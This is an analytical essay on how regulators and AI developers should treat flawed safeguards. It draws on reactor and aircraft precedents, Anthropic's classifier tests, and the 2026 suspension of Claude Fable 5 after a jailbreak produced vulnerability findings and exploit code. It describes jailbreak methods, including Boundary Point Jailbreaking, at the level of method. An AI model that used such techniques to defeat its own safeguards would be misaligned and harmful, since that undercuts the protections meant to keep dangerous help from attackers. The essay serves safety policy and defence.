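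It is fairer to judge a decision by whether the people who made it checked the assumption it depended on. The FAA could have asked for a simulator trial in which ordinary airline pilots faced an MCAS fault with all the alarms sounding. By the rule of thumb used earlier, about 300 pilots would have had to handle the fault without a failure to support the estimate of one in 100. But if one pilot in four would fail, a trial of only ten would have had a 94 percent chance of at least one failure. Pilots expect trouble in a simulator, so even a good result would have called for some caution.

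The NRC had no equally direct test, because a full inspection required the shutdown that FirstEnergy wanted to postpone. It could still have asked for the records and photographs from the 2000 outage and had a corrosion specialist review them before approving the delay.

Regulators could also measure how reliable interim judgements are. When workers repair or replace a doubtful component, they can often test whether the old one would have worked. Regulators could compare those results with the original decisions to learn how often the judgements were wrong, including in the many cases where no accident followed.

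## Whether the presumption can hold for AI safeguards under attack

The safeguards on an AI model have to work against people who are trying to defeat them, whereas nobody was trying to make the Davis-Besse reactor leak or the 737 MAX crash. This difference changes what counts as evidence that a safeguard works, and how far a company can rely on it once someone finds a flaw.

### What qualifies an AI safeguard

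A safeguard against misuse has to withstand an attacker, much as a pump motor has to withstand steam in an accident test. The developer has to specify who the attacker is, what they want and how long they will keep trying.

An early documented example is Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a policy of applying stricter safeguards once it could not rule out that a model would significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The stricter standard, ASL-3, required protection against "persistent attempts to misuse" a model's ability to give such help.

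Anthropic did not quantify this standard because it had no solid real-world statistics on such attacks. It took the standard to require identifying the most likely paths to harm and putting significant obstacles in them. It acknowledged that others might read the standard more strictly, for example as requiring safeguards that never fail.

Anthropic assumed an attacker who would need weeks or months and dozens of answers from the model. The main danger was therefore a universal jailbreak that left most of the model's ability intact, especially one that anybody could find with a web search. Anthropic's main analysis left out attackers who need only a short conversation, though Anthropic was unsure how likely such attackers were.

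It relied on several safeguards in addition to refusal training.

- Classifiers screened inputs and outputs in real time.
- Slower, more powerful classifiers looked for jailbreaks afterwards.
- Staff vetted customers who needed an exemption from the real-time classifiers.
- A bug bounty paid outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak.
- Contractors watched public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen access keys.
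- A rapid response plan set out how staff would fix a jailbreak, often within one to ten days.

The most informative test was a public contest in which red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model protected by an earlier set of classifiers. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got answers to all eight. Each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. In a previous study with 405 invited red-teamers, more than 3,000 hours of work produced no universal jailbreak that gave nearly as much detail as an unguarded model.

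Anthropic then ran automated tests on the classifiers it intended to release. It combined 25 harmful biology questions with known jailbreak methods to make 10,000 test cases, and the classifiers blocked 99.7 percent of them. They also blocked 98.3 percent of another set of attacks that had worked against an early version. An older system that had resisted human attackers well blocked 93.1 percent of that set.

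In reactor terms, this is qualification by testing a similar component. The contest used larger classifiers, which guarded against a different type of weapon and produced more false alarms than Anthropic would accept in a product. The company warned that the released version might be weaker. The automated tests provide some of the missing evidence about that version, but only for attacks that people had already invented.

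Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available for no more than one day in every five to ten. A limit of one day in ten would permit one such jailbreak about every 100 days if each repair took ten days, or one every ten days if each repair took one day.

A single jailbreak therefore doesn't put these safeguards below their standard. They would fall short if jailbreaks appeared more often or remained usable for longer than Anthropic expected. By contrast, the pump motor's qualification does not depend on how quickly the plant can repair it.

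### What developers have promised to do about a weak safeguard

In the 2025 report, Anthropic promised to investigate and take "appropriate corrective action within 30 days" if it learned of a change that could materially weaken its argument. It listed possible responses, such as additional classifiers or higher bounties, but did not commit to any of them. Under an earlier plan, from October 2024, staff who could not patch a jailbreak immediately would be able to compensate by changing the model's instructions to reinforce its safety limits (Anthropic 2026, policy page).

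GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic also promised in its original policy to pause developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate protections in place before they reached the next level of capability. That promise was about preparing for more capable models, so it did not clearly cover a safeguard that weakened after release.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has been in force since July. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, with classifiers at least as robust as the original ones, but that it can't guarantee protection against attackers who keep adapting. It will generally disclose any departure from its published practices in its next Risk Report, which comes out every three to six months. The policy also requires some analyses between reports, but the listed triggers are new models, not weakened safeguards.

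The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires a Safeguards Report for models that reach a dangerous level of capability. The report sets out how severe harm could happen, which safeguards address each route, how well they work and how much risk remains. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that safeguards are "not working as expected", it commits to checking the information and reviewing whether the safeguards are still sufficient. The framework sets no deadline for this, although an internal advisory group can fast-track urgent cases. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

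*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework. By November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or public release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

Google DeepMind researchers also favour safety cases. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes an inability case, which is based on the claim that the model isn't capable enough to be dangerous, from a control case, which relies on safeguards. A jailbreak directly threatens a control case but should not affect a sound inability case, which doesn't depend on safeguards.

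Neither Anthropic's 30-day rule nor OpenAI's duty to review sets a default for whether the model stays available in the meantime, so the company keeps offering it unless someone decides otherwise. In practice this is close to the reactor presumption, but without the NRC's detailed rules on when the presumption ends.

### Attackers, publicity and shared flaws

The reactor presumption works best when a flaw and the need for the safeguard are unrelated. For example, a missing steam test on a motor doesn't make a pipe more likely to break. When an AI safeguard is under attack, the two are related, because attackers keep trying until they find a weakness and then use it again.

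This makes an average block rate misleading. A classifier that stops 99.7 percent of 10,000 attacks lets about 30 through. If those misses were random, an attacker would have almost no chance of getting 30 answers in a row. But an attacker who notices that one method works can try it on every question.

The number of attackers matters too, because one person who finds a universal jailbreak can publish it for others to use. About one in 85 of the people who passed the first question in Anthropic's contest went on to find a universal jailbreak. If people outside the contest had the same chance, a group of 100 would have about a 70 percent chance of finding at least one, and a group of 1,000 would almost certainly find one.

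The same classifiers normally apply to every user of a model, so a jailbreak that works for one person will probably work for others. This is a common-cause failure, like the one with two pump motors of the same type, so running a second copy of the classifier would not help.

Test results can also go out of date quickly because attack methods change, whereas a steam test of a motor stays useful for years because steam doesn't. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says developers should keep updating their threat models, the accounts of how attackers could cause harm. Attackers may also need less time as they automate the work. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes an automated system that ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours, with a success rate of around 85 percent. This is weak evidence about models behind strong classifiers,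 but it suggests that an estimate of the hours of human work an attack takes may not stay accurate.

AI developers have two advantages over reactor owners. The more obvious one is that they can change a safeguard faster. Plants needed years to replace Thermo-Lag fire barriers, while a company that runs a model on its own computers can change the classifier for all its users at once.

The other advantage is that AI safeguards can work in different ways. Someone who gets past a real-time classifier may still leave a suspicious pattern of requests that a slower monitor could detect. OpenAI likewise says that if one of its layers fails, others help to prevent harm, limit it or alert staff.

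How much a second layer of safeguards helps depends on whether it misses the same attacks as the first. Suppose each layer misses one attack in ten. One attack in 100 gets past both if their misses are unrelated, but one in ten does if they miss the same attacks. Attackers push the rate towards one in ten, because they will discard methods that get past only one layer.

### Interim risk after a jailbreak becomes public

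The interim-risk formula given earlier assumes a steady demand rate. If attempts can jump, analysts can calculate each day separately and add the results:

added successes = sum over all days of (attempts that day × increase in success rate)

Suppose attackers make 20 attempts a day with a new jailbreak, and 20 percent of them succeed. A sound safeguard would have stopped them all, and the repair takes five days. The flaw then leads to 20 successful bypasses. If someone publishes the method after the second day and attempts rise to 2,000 a day, the total is about 1,200. (All these figures are invented.)

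| What happens | Successful bypasses |
|---|---|
| The method stays private until the repair on day five | 20 |
| Someone publishes it after day two, and the repair comes on day five | 1,208 |
| Someone publishes it after day two, and a full repair follows in 12 hours | 208 |
| As above, but the repair only cuts the success rate to 2 percent, and attempts continue until day five | 308 |

Each day before the method is published adds four successful attacks, and each day afterwards adds 400. A company that set a limit of 100 would have 25 days to repair the flaw if the method stayed private, but only six hours if it were public from the start. The company therefore has to be ready to restrict access within hours, even when it expects to have weeks for the repair.

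The figures also show why a bug bounty can be worth the money. If outsiders report a jailbreak privately and the company fixes it before anyone publishes it, most of the added risk never arises. But without a public warning, customers and other developers may not know that they should take precautions, while a warning may encourage more people to look for the jailbreak. By contrast, the NRC could send every plant a bulletin about a weakness in fire barriers or anchor bolts without making fires or earthquakes more likely.

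### From a successful bypass to actual harm

A bypass means only that someone got an answer the safeguard should have blocked. The 1,200 successes might come mostly from curious users and researchers, or from a few people repeating the same question. To estimate the harm, analysts also need to know how many attackers are serious, how much the answers help them and whether they could carry out the rest of their plans.

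Suppose one in 1,000 successful bypasses is by a serious attacker, and the answers raise that person's chance of causing a disaster by one percentage point. The 1,200 bypasses would then add about a one in 80 chance of a disaster, which most people would consider far too high. If only one in a million were by a serious attacker, the added chance would be about one in 80,000. The share of bypasses by serious attackers is hard to measure.

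A jailbreak may also make the model less useful. Anthropic tested this with 24 people who had scientific backgrounds but no experience in biology. They had up to 16 hours to write a plan for acquiring a dangerous virus. One group could use only internet searches, another had a model with no safeguards, and the third had a model with safeguards and a tool that applied a working jailbreak to it.

The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than the others. The group with the jailbroken model did about as well as the group using internet searches, even though it had an extra day because of technical problems. This is encouraging, but with only eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the jailbroken model. It also tested only one jailbreak, and Anthropic warned against assuming that others would weaken the model as much.

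The delay that safeguards impose also depends on how many separate days of help an attacker needs. If publicly known jailbreaks are available one day in ten, someone who needs 60 separate days of help would have to wait about 600 days. But someone who could ask all their questions in one sitting might need only one day when a jailbreak is available. Anthropic's claim that its safeguards were sufficient therefore depends on its assumption that attackers need continuing advice while they work.

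### Linking red-team effort to response time

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) show how a developer could connect these factors. Three of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI.

Their hypothetical developer asks experts to write a representative set of harmful requests. It then pays a red team to get answers to as many as possible and records how long each person takes. A separate test measures how much time people lose when the developer bans their accounts. Together, the results show how much work an attacker would need for a given number of answers.

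The developer uses this to estimate the yearly risk:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

- a is the number of attempts a year, where an attempt means a serious project of more than two weeks.
- D is the expected damage if an attempt succeeds.
- p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t on the project.
- f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend.

Safeguards reduce the risk by making attackers take longer to reach the same chance of success. An attacker who makes Q requests a day needs r/Q days to make r requests to an unguarded model. Evading the safeguards adds E(r) days, for a total of r/Q + E(r) days.

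For example, suppose a project needs 100 answers from a model at five a day, which would take 20 days, and jailbreaking adds 40 days. Of the 40 people who attempt the project each year, half would spend 20 days on it, but only one in 20 would spend 60. A tenth of those who finish succeed. With these invented figures, there would be two successful attacks a year with an unguarded model and 0.2 with the safeguards. To find how much risk its own model adds, the developer would also subtract the attacks that would have succeeded without any AI model.

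A public universal jailbreak removes the extra 40 days, so the risk eventually returns to two attacks a year. The increase is delayed because new attackers still need 20 days to get their answers. Clymer and colleagues use this delay to judge how quickly the developer has to respond.

They simulated a case in which a universal jailbreak suddenly made the safeguards useless. With their example figures, three months passed before the estimated risk rose above the developer's limit. A developer that always repaired the safeguards or restricted access within one month would therefore stay under that limit. The red team would have to keep working throughout deployment so that the developer noticed the failure in time.

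This is a version of the numerical cap on interim risk, in which the developer may keep offering a model with a broken safeguard as long as the forecast stays below the limit.

Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and call the one-month period arbitrary. They also assume that a new jailbreak does not change the number or timing of attempts. The example with 2,000 attempts a day shows why that assumption could be wrong. But their "attempts" are long projects rather than single prompts, and publicity may attract many more curious users than people prepared to spend weeks on a weapon. The assumption may therefore hold fairly well for biological weapons, but a developer should check it.

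A month would be much too long for some other harms. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Someone who jailbroke such a model might do serious damage in a day. Clymer and colleagues leave open how to handle threats this fast. A developer facing them would need safeguards that hold from the start or a way to restrict access almost immediately.

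### How long it takes to find and fix a jailbreak

Recent tests show large differences between developers. *AI Security Leaderboard* (August 2026) reports many universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It reports none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, either by random search or with expert guidance. A failed search shows only that a jailbreak would take more effort than the testers spent. Still, a general rule that AI safeguards deserve trust, or that they don't, would clearly be wrong for some of these models.

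The results also depend on what testers count as a universal jailbreak.

- In the leaderboard, the method has to succeed more than 75 percent of the time in at least one area of misuse.
- In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which tests a newer generation of classifiers, red-teamers have to answer eight harmful questions. An answer counts if it earns at least half the score of one from an unguarded model.
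- For Clymer and colleagues, the answers have to be as good as those from an unguarded model.

A safeguard could therefore have a universal jailbreak under one definition and none under another. If a company discovers a flaw, it should judge the flaw by the definition from its original tests. Otherwise, it may appear to meet a standard that it has quietly changed.

The most detailed figures on repair times come from Anthropic. Its staff took about 16,000 prompts from an earlier red-teaming exercise and split them by date. They used a language model to generate variations on the older attacks, then trained a classifier on these. The success rate of the newer attacks fell from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, though deploying it could take days.

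Those newer attacks came from people who had never faced the retrained classifier. Real attackers would see that their method no longer worked and try another, so the improvement might be smaller in practice. The repair also raised the false alarm rate on one set of advanced biology questions from 17.9 to 21.5 percent. Anthropic expected that more sophisticated attacks could require new defences that take weeks or months to develop.

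A repair may also cover only part of the problem. In the leaderboard's tests, expert guidance produced universal jailbreaks for biological misuse on Grok 4.3 but none on Grok 4.5. In every other area, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

### Does one bypass end the presumption?

Supporters of a presumption can argue that the safety function belongs to the whole set of safeguards, which is meant to stop an attacker from getting enough help to cause a disaster rather than to block every bad prompt. If someone gets past a classifier but the monitor catches them on the second day, the safeguards have worked. And if a company automatically had to withdraw a model after any bypass, it could hardly keep one in service, because determined people will nearly always find a bypass. Researchers might also hesitate to report flaws, as engineers might under DOE's rule.

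Critics can answer that the evidence for an AI safeguard is largely that attacks on it have failed. The pump motor that missed a test may still work, but a jailbroken classifier has failed under the conditions it was supposed to withstand. The NRC doesn't let a plant presume that a pump works after it fails a required test, and a company has no better reason to presume that its classifier works after a jailbreak.

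The critics are right about a universal jailbreak that leaves most of the model's ability intact. Such a jailbreak has a substantive effect on the safety function, so the company should need new evidence before relying on the safeguards again. That evidence might come from the other layers, but it has to concern this jailbreak. The general fact that the company has several layers would be inadequate evidence, like the motor's ten years of starts in a cool room.

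A bypass doesn't always discredit the original tests. Anthropic's contest suggested that a skilled person would need at least 33 hours to find a universal jailbreak. An expert finding one after 50 hours would be consistent with that estimate, and the main concern would be how quickly Anthropic could fix the flaw. If a beginner finds one in an afternoon, the estimate was probably wrong, and patching that one method would not restore confidence in it. A narrow jailbreak that yields a few vague answers gives little reason to end the presumption in either case.

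### Measurements that could settle the disagreement

The argument about layers depends on the share of successful bypasses that the remaining safeguards catch, which developers can measure. A monitor's average detection rate is not enough, because the monitor may catch nine in ten ordinary attacks but only one in ten of those that get past the real-time classifier. Anthropic planned to run its monitoring classifiers on traffic from its bug bounty, which would provide this kind of evidence. By the rule of thumb used earlier, if monitors caught all 60 of 60 different bypasses, their true miss rate would probably be below 5 percent, at least for attacks of that kind.

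Developers could also measure how long each fix lasts by asking skilled red-teamers who know about the fix to break the system again. If breaking it takes longer each time, the safeguards are improving. If it takes 30 hours after every fix, the developer is removing individual jailbreaks without making the next one harder to find.

OpenAI lists the time taken to patch a known jailbreak as one possible measure of a safeguard. This figure would be more useful alongside the number of attempts before and after the jailbreak is published, which developers can estimate from their own records. For slow threats, larger trials with the strongest available jailbreaks would show how much help attackers get. For fast threats, a company could run an unannounced drill and time how long its staff take to cut off access.

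## When a flaw justifies withdrawing an AI model: the suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the United States government forced Anthropic to withdraw a widely used model, Claude Fable 5, over a jailbreak. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes this as the first time a government's intervention led to the suspension of general access to a model. Fable 5 returned within three weeks, without public agreement on how serious the flaw had been.

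### From release to withdrawal in three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, together with Claude Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work.

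Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the information reached officials through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

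At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It barred the company from giving foreign nationals, including its own employees, access to either model without a licence, wherever they lived. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, recorded the cut-off with a script that sent Fable 5 a message about once a minute. He lost access at 9:59 pm, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived.

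The models came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 US companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier.

Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first. The government had approved a list of organisations that could use it, and was therefore relying on access controls instead of classifiers. A jailbreak matters much less if the government already trusts every user with the unguarded capability.

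### The government's reasons

The government's reasons are known mainly from remarks by officials and a letter from Lutnick to Anthropic that reporters obtained. In iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Reuters reported that Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get hold of the models. Bloomberg, which also saw the letter, reported in The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* that he cited export-control laws but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Lutnick also did not explain how the jailbreak increased the risk.

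Officials also objected to Anthropic's conduct. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official saying the company's handling of the flaw had damaged the government's trust. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (CNAS, 2026), an analysis from a Washington think tank, says Commerce acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily.

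If trust was the main problem, proof that the flaw was minor would not fully address the government's concern. A regulator that lets operators judge their own safeguards needs them to take reports of flaws seriously. But outsiders can't easily check a claim about lost trust, and the two sides were already in dispute. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist.

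The government does not appear to have published the Amazon report, its own assessment of the jailbreak, or the standard Fable 5 had to meet to return. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports only that Commerce lifted the controls after reviewing national security concerns. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Outsiders cannot tell from these statements how much risk officials thought the new classifier had removed.

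The best argument for the order is the general argument for restricting first. On 12 June officials had a report that people could get hacking help from a model with exceptional hacking ability. The administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". A skilled attacker might do serious damage with such help in a day, and Anthropic could switch the model off within hours.

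But the order lacked the other parts of a restrict-first procedure. Under the Department of Energy's rule, a contractor knows what evaluation it must submit, and the department's guide sets a timetable. Lutnick explained how to apply for a licence, but he imposed the restriction "until further notice" and, according to Bloomberg, did not identify the problem Anthropic had to solve.

### Anthropic's reply

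Anthropic responded the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order. It said the vulnerabilities in a demonstration of the technique were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass.

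Anthropic also argued that its safeguards still met their standard. Before launch, its own staff, outside firms and the US and UK governments had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak. The company had warned at launch that people would find narrow ones. It wrote that if a narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall, developers would essentially have to stop releasing new models. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

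On 30 June Anthropic published its own comparison. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities described in the Amazon report. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in this result, but Amazon and the government also had the report and could have contradicted Anthropic.

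The comparison covers only the code in the report. It is good evidence that the answers Amazon obtained gave an attacker nothing new, but much weaker evidence about what the same prompts would produce on harder code, where the model behind Fable 5 can find flaws that other models miss. Anthropic wrote that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but it did not describe a test on harder code.

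Such a test would be fairly simple. Testers could collect 50 vulnerabilities that Mythos 5 finds and Opus 4.8 doesn't, then use Amazon's technique to make Fable 5 look for them. If it found none, the rule of thumb used earlier would put its success rate on such vulnerabilities below about 6 percent.

The exploit code is also awkward for Anthropic. In its statement of 12 June, the company mentioned only that Fable 5 had identified vulnerabilities. In early July it published a list of what the classifiers are supposed to block, which includes exploit development. By that list, the classifiers should have blocked the exploit code, even if any other model could have written the same code.

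### Outside opinion

On 14 June more than 80 security specialists, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a newsletter article for security staff, repeats Anthropic's view that the bypass involved routine defensive work. It also points to a podcast in which the security expert Katie Moussouris discussed parts of the Amazon report that she had reviewed.

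Others saw more reason to worry. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* uses the Fable 5 case to argue that even limited jailbreaks are dangerous in high-risk fields. CNAS considered the severity of the flaw unresolved and reported that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken Fable 5. It also pointed to Anthropic's launch documents, which reported that the UK AI Security Institute had built a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model acts on its own. Anthropic said the jailbreak wasn't universal.

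Some critics objected mainly to the process. DeepLearning.AI, which disclosed that its founder Andrew Ng sits on Amazon's board, wanted a predictable procedure with known standards. CNAS proposed scaling the response to the risk, from a patch, to access only for users who verify their identity, to withdrawal from the public. Reddie called export controls a blunt tool for the purpose.

The public evidence supports a short restriction better than the roughly 18 days Fable 5 stayed offline. Officials could reasonably have wanted a day or two to check an alarming report. But the most important check was running other models on the same code, which doesn't take long. Anthropic said it had already validated the report's findings against GPT-5.5 when it issued its first statement.

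A narrower restriction might also have worked, in which Anthropic kept Fable 5 available for most purposes and sent everything that looked like cybersecurity to Opus 4.8, as it already did with blocked requests. But a classifier would have had to recognise those requests, and the classifier was the component in doubt, so Anthropic would have had to set it very cautiously until it was repaired.

The withdrawal also reduced safety, because defenders lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Glasswing partners used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, or roughly 1,000 a day. The partners could probably still use an earlier Mythos model during the suspension, so the loss would have been smaller than that rate suggests.

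### The safety margin

Anthropic's claim that the bypass was minor depends on where it sets the boundary of its classifiers. It divides cybersecurity requests into four groups.

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders.
- High-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, are routine for some security professionals but would also serve a criminal.
- Low-risk dual uses include finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find.
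- Benign uses include debugging and installing security updates.

The classifiers are meant to block the first two groups. Anthropic also has them block a large share of low-risk requests and some benign ones. It calls this deliberate over-blocking a safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

An example with invented numbers shows how the margin limits a jailbreak. Suppose a classifier gives each request a danger score between 0 and 1. The developer would block requests scoring 0.5 or higher without a margin, but blocks those scoring 0.2 or higher with one. An attacker then finds a disguise that lowers any request's score by 0.25.

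| Request | Normal score | Disguised score | Result without margin | Result with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search code for common flaws | 0.4 | 0.15 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Write an exploit | 0.7 | 0.45 | Allowed | Blocked |
| Build a chain of exploits | 0.9 | 0.65 | Blocked | Blocked |

With the margin, the attacker gains only a search for common flaws, which the developer would have allowed if it had set no margin. Anthropic says the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June were of this minor kind. A universal jailbreak would be a disguise that lowered every score by 0.8, so that all three requests got through.

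Engineers use margins in much the same way. A bolt with a safety factor of four can lose half its strength and still hold up its pipe, although the plant has to restore the margin. On Anthropic's account, Fable 5's safeguards were similarly weakened but still working after the Amazon report.

The comparison is weaker in two respects. Engineers can measure a bolt's remaining strength, but nobody can reliably measure how far a disguised request is from the dangerous ones. Also, nothing in a pipe deliberately seeks out the weakest bolt, while an attacker whose disguise works on low-risk requests will try to improve it.

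Attackers already have a method for making such improvements. According to CNAS, the UK AI Security Institute developed it in February 2026 and calls it Boundary Point Jailbreaking. The attacker starts with harmful prompts that the model refuses, and adds random distortions until some versions get through. The attacker then refines the attack text to keep the share that gets through high while removing the distortion, until readable prompts work. Small successes help an attacker find larger ones, so a developer should treat a breach of the margin as a warning even if it does no harm.

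### The cost in false alarms

The margin also blocks harmless requests. In the example, it would block a debugging question with a score of 0.25. Because harmful requests are rare, false alarms can outnumber them. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and the classifiers wrongly block one benign request in 100, they block about 100 harmless requests for every harmful one.

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags benign coding and debugging requests more often than the old one, but did not say how much more often. After Fable 5 returned, some users complained that it refused basic biology questions and restricted their coding work. The Resilient Cyber article reports that when its author was using Fable 5 to look for research on jailbreaks, a classifier passed the request to Opus 4.8. He still had a model to work with, so this kind of false alarm is less disruptive than an outright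 refusal.

In October Anthropic eased the burden on security professionals by expanding a programme that verifies who they are and what work they do. Help Net Security reports a test of a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, on ten multi-stage hacking challenges with five attempts at each.

| Access level | Trials blocked | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|
| No verification | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
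| Defense Access, for teams protecting their own systems | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team Access, for authorised attack testing | 0 | 34 |

The test measured how much the safeguards withhold from each group of users, not how well they resist jailbreaks. The difference between the first and last rows is very large. A developer that knows who is asking can use a much smaller safety margin. In June Anthropic could not even tell foreign users from American ones, so an order about some of its users resulted in all of them losing access.

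### A block rate for one technique

Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the technique described in the Amazon report in over 99 percent of cases. It did not say how many attempts this figure is based on, how much the testers varied the wording, or how often the classifier blocks related techniques.

Even for this technique, a high block rate protects less if an attacker can keep trying. If one attempt in 100 succeeded and each attempt were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 69 tries. Anthropic responds that the few responses that get through may contain some information, but too little detail to help an attacker. It should also be fairly easy for a monitor to notice someone who sends the same blocked request 69 times.

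The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, examined both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". This helps Anthropic's case because CAISI belongs to the department that had ordered the restrictions, but a statement from CAISI itself would be better evidence. Resilient Cyber says CAISI also verified the 99 percent figure, a claim Anthropic did not make.

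### The draft severity scale

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to measure how bad a jailbreak was. In early July, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with its Glasswing partners. Raters use the scale to score a jailbreak on four axes.

- Capability gain, measured against the tools attackers already have, gets the top score of 4 for output at the level of an expert or help that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
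- Breadth is the number of different targets or types of attack for which the same technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public one gets full marks, and one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter keeps secret gets 0.

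Raters add the scores and convert the total into a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is.

Raters may raise the computed level, for instance if nobody can fix the flaw soon or if it becomes much worse when combined with another open jailbreak, but they may not lower it. The draft is unclear about whether they may also raise a CJS-0 rating when the scoring stopped at the first axis.

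According to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026), Anthropic gives a public prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack as an example of CJS-4, and a standard database attack taken from common tutorials as an example of CJS-0.

The ban on lowering a score should stop a developer from understating an embarrassing result. But it doesn't constrain judgements on the first axis, where the process ends if the gain is judged to be zero. By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the gain was zero, so the jailbreak that led to Fable 5's withdrawal would be rated CJS-0.

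### Log4Shell before and after disclosure

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. The flaw was in Log4j, a free logging program that many companies had built into their software. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to log a specially written line of text.

Suppose that someone jailbreaks a model and it finds Log4Shell in the Log4j code. The rating depends on the date.

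| | December 2021, before disclosure | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the jailbroken model | Identifies Log4Shell | Identifies Log4Shell |
| Other tools that can find the flaw | None, by assumption | Every scanner |
| Capability gain | High | Zero |
| Other three axes | Raters score them and add the results | Raters skip them |
| Level | Above CJS-0 | CJS-0 |

In the first case, the total could still be too low. If the technique worked only on Log4Shell, it would score 0 for breadth, and if its discoverer kept it secret, it might also score 0 for discoverability. Raters could then raise the level, because the draft names a new, hard-to-find and critical vulnerability in widely used software as a reason to do so.

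### Measuring against a moving baseline

A baseline that changes with the available tools suits the decision whether to withdraw a model. When every scanner can find Log4Shell, taking a model offline because it can also find that vulnerability would protect nobody. The interim-risk formula likewise counts only the harm that the flaw adds.

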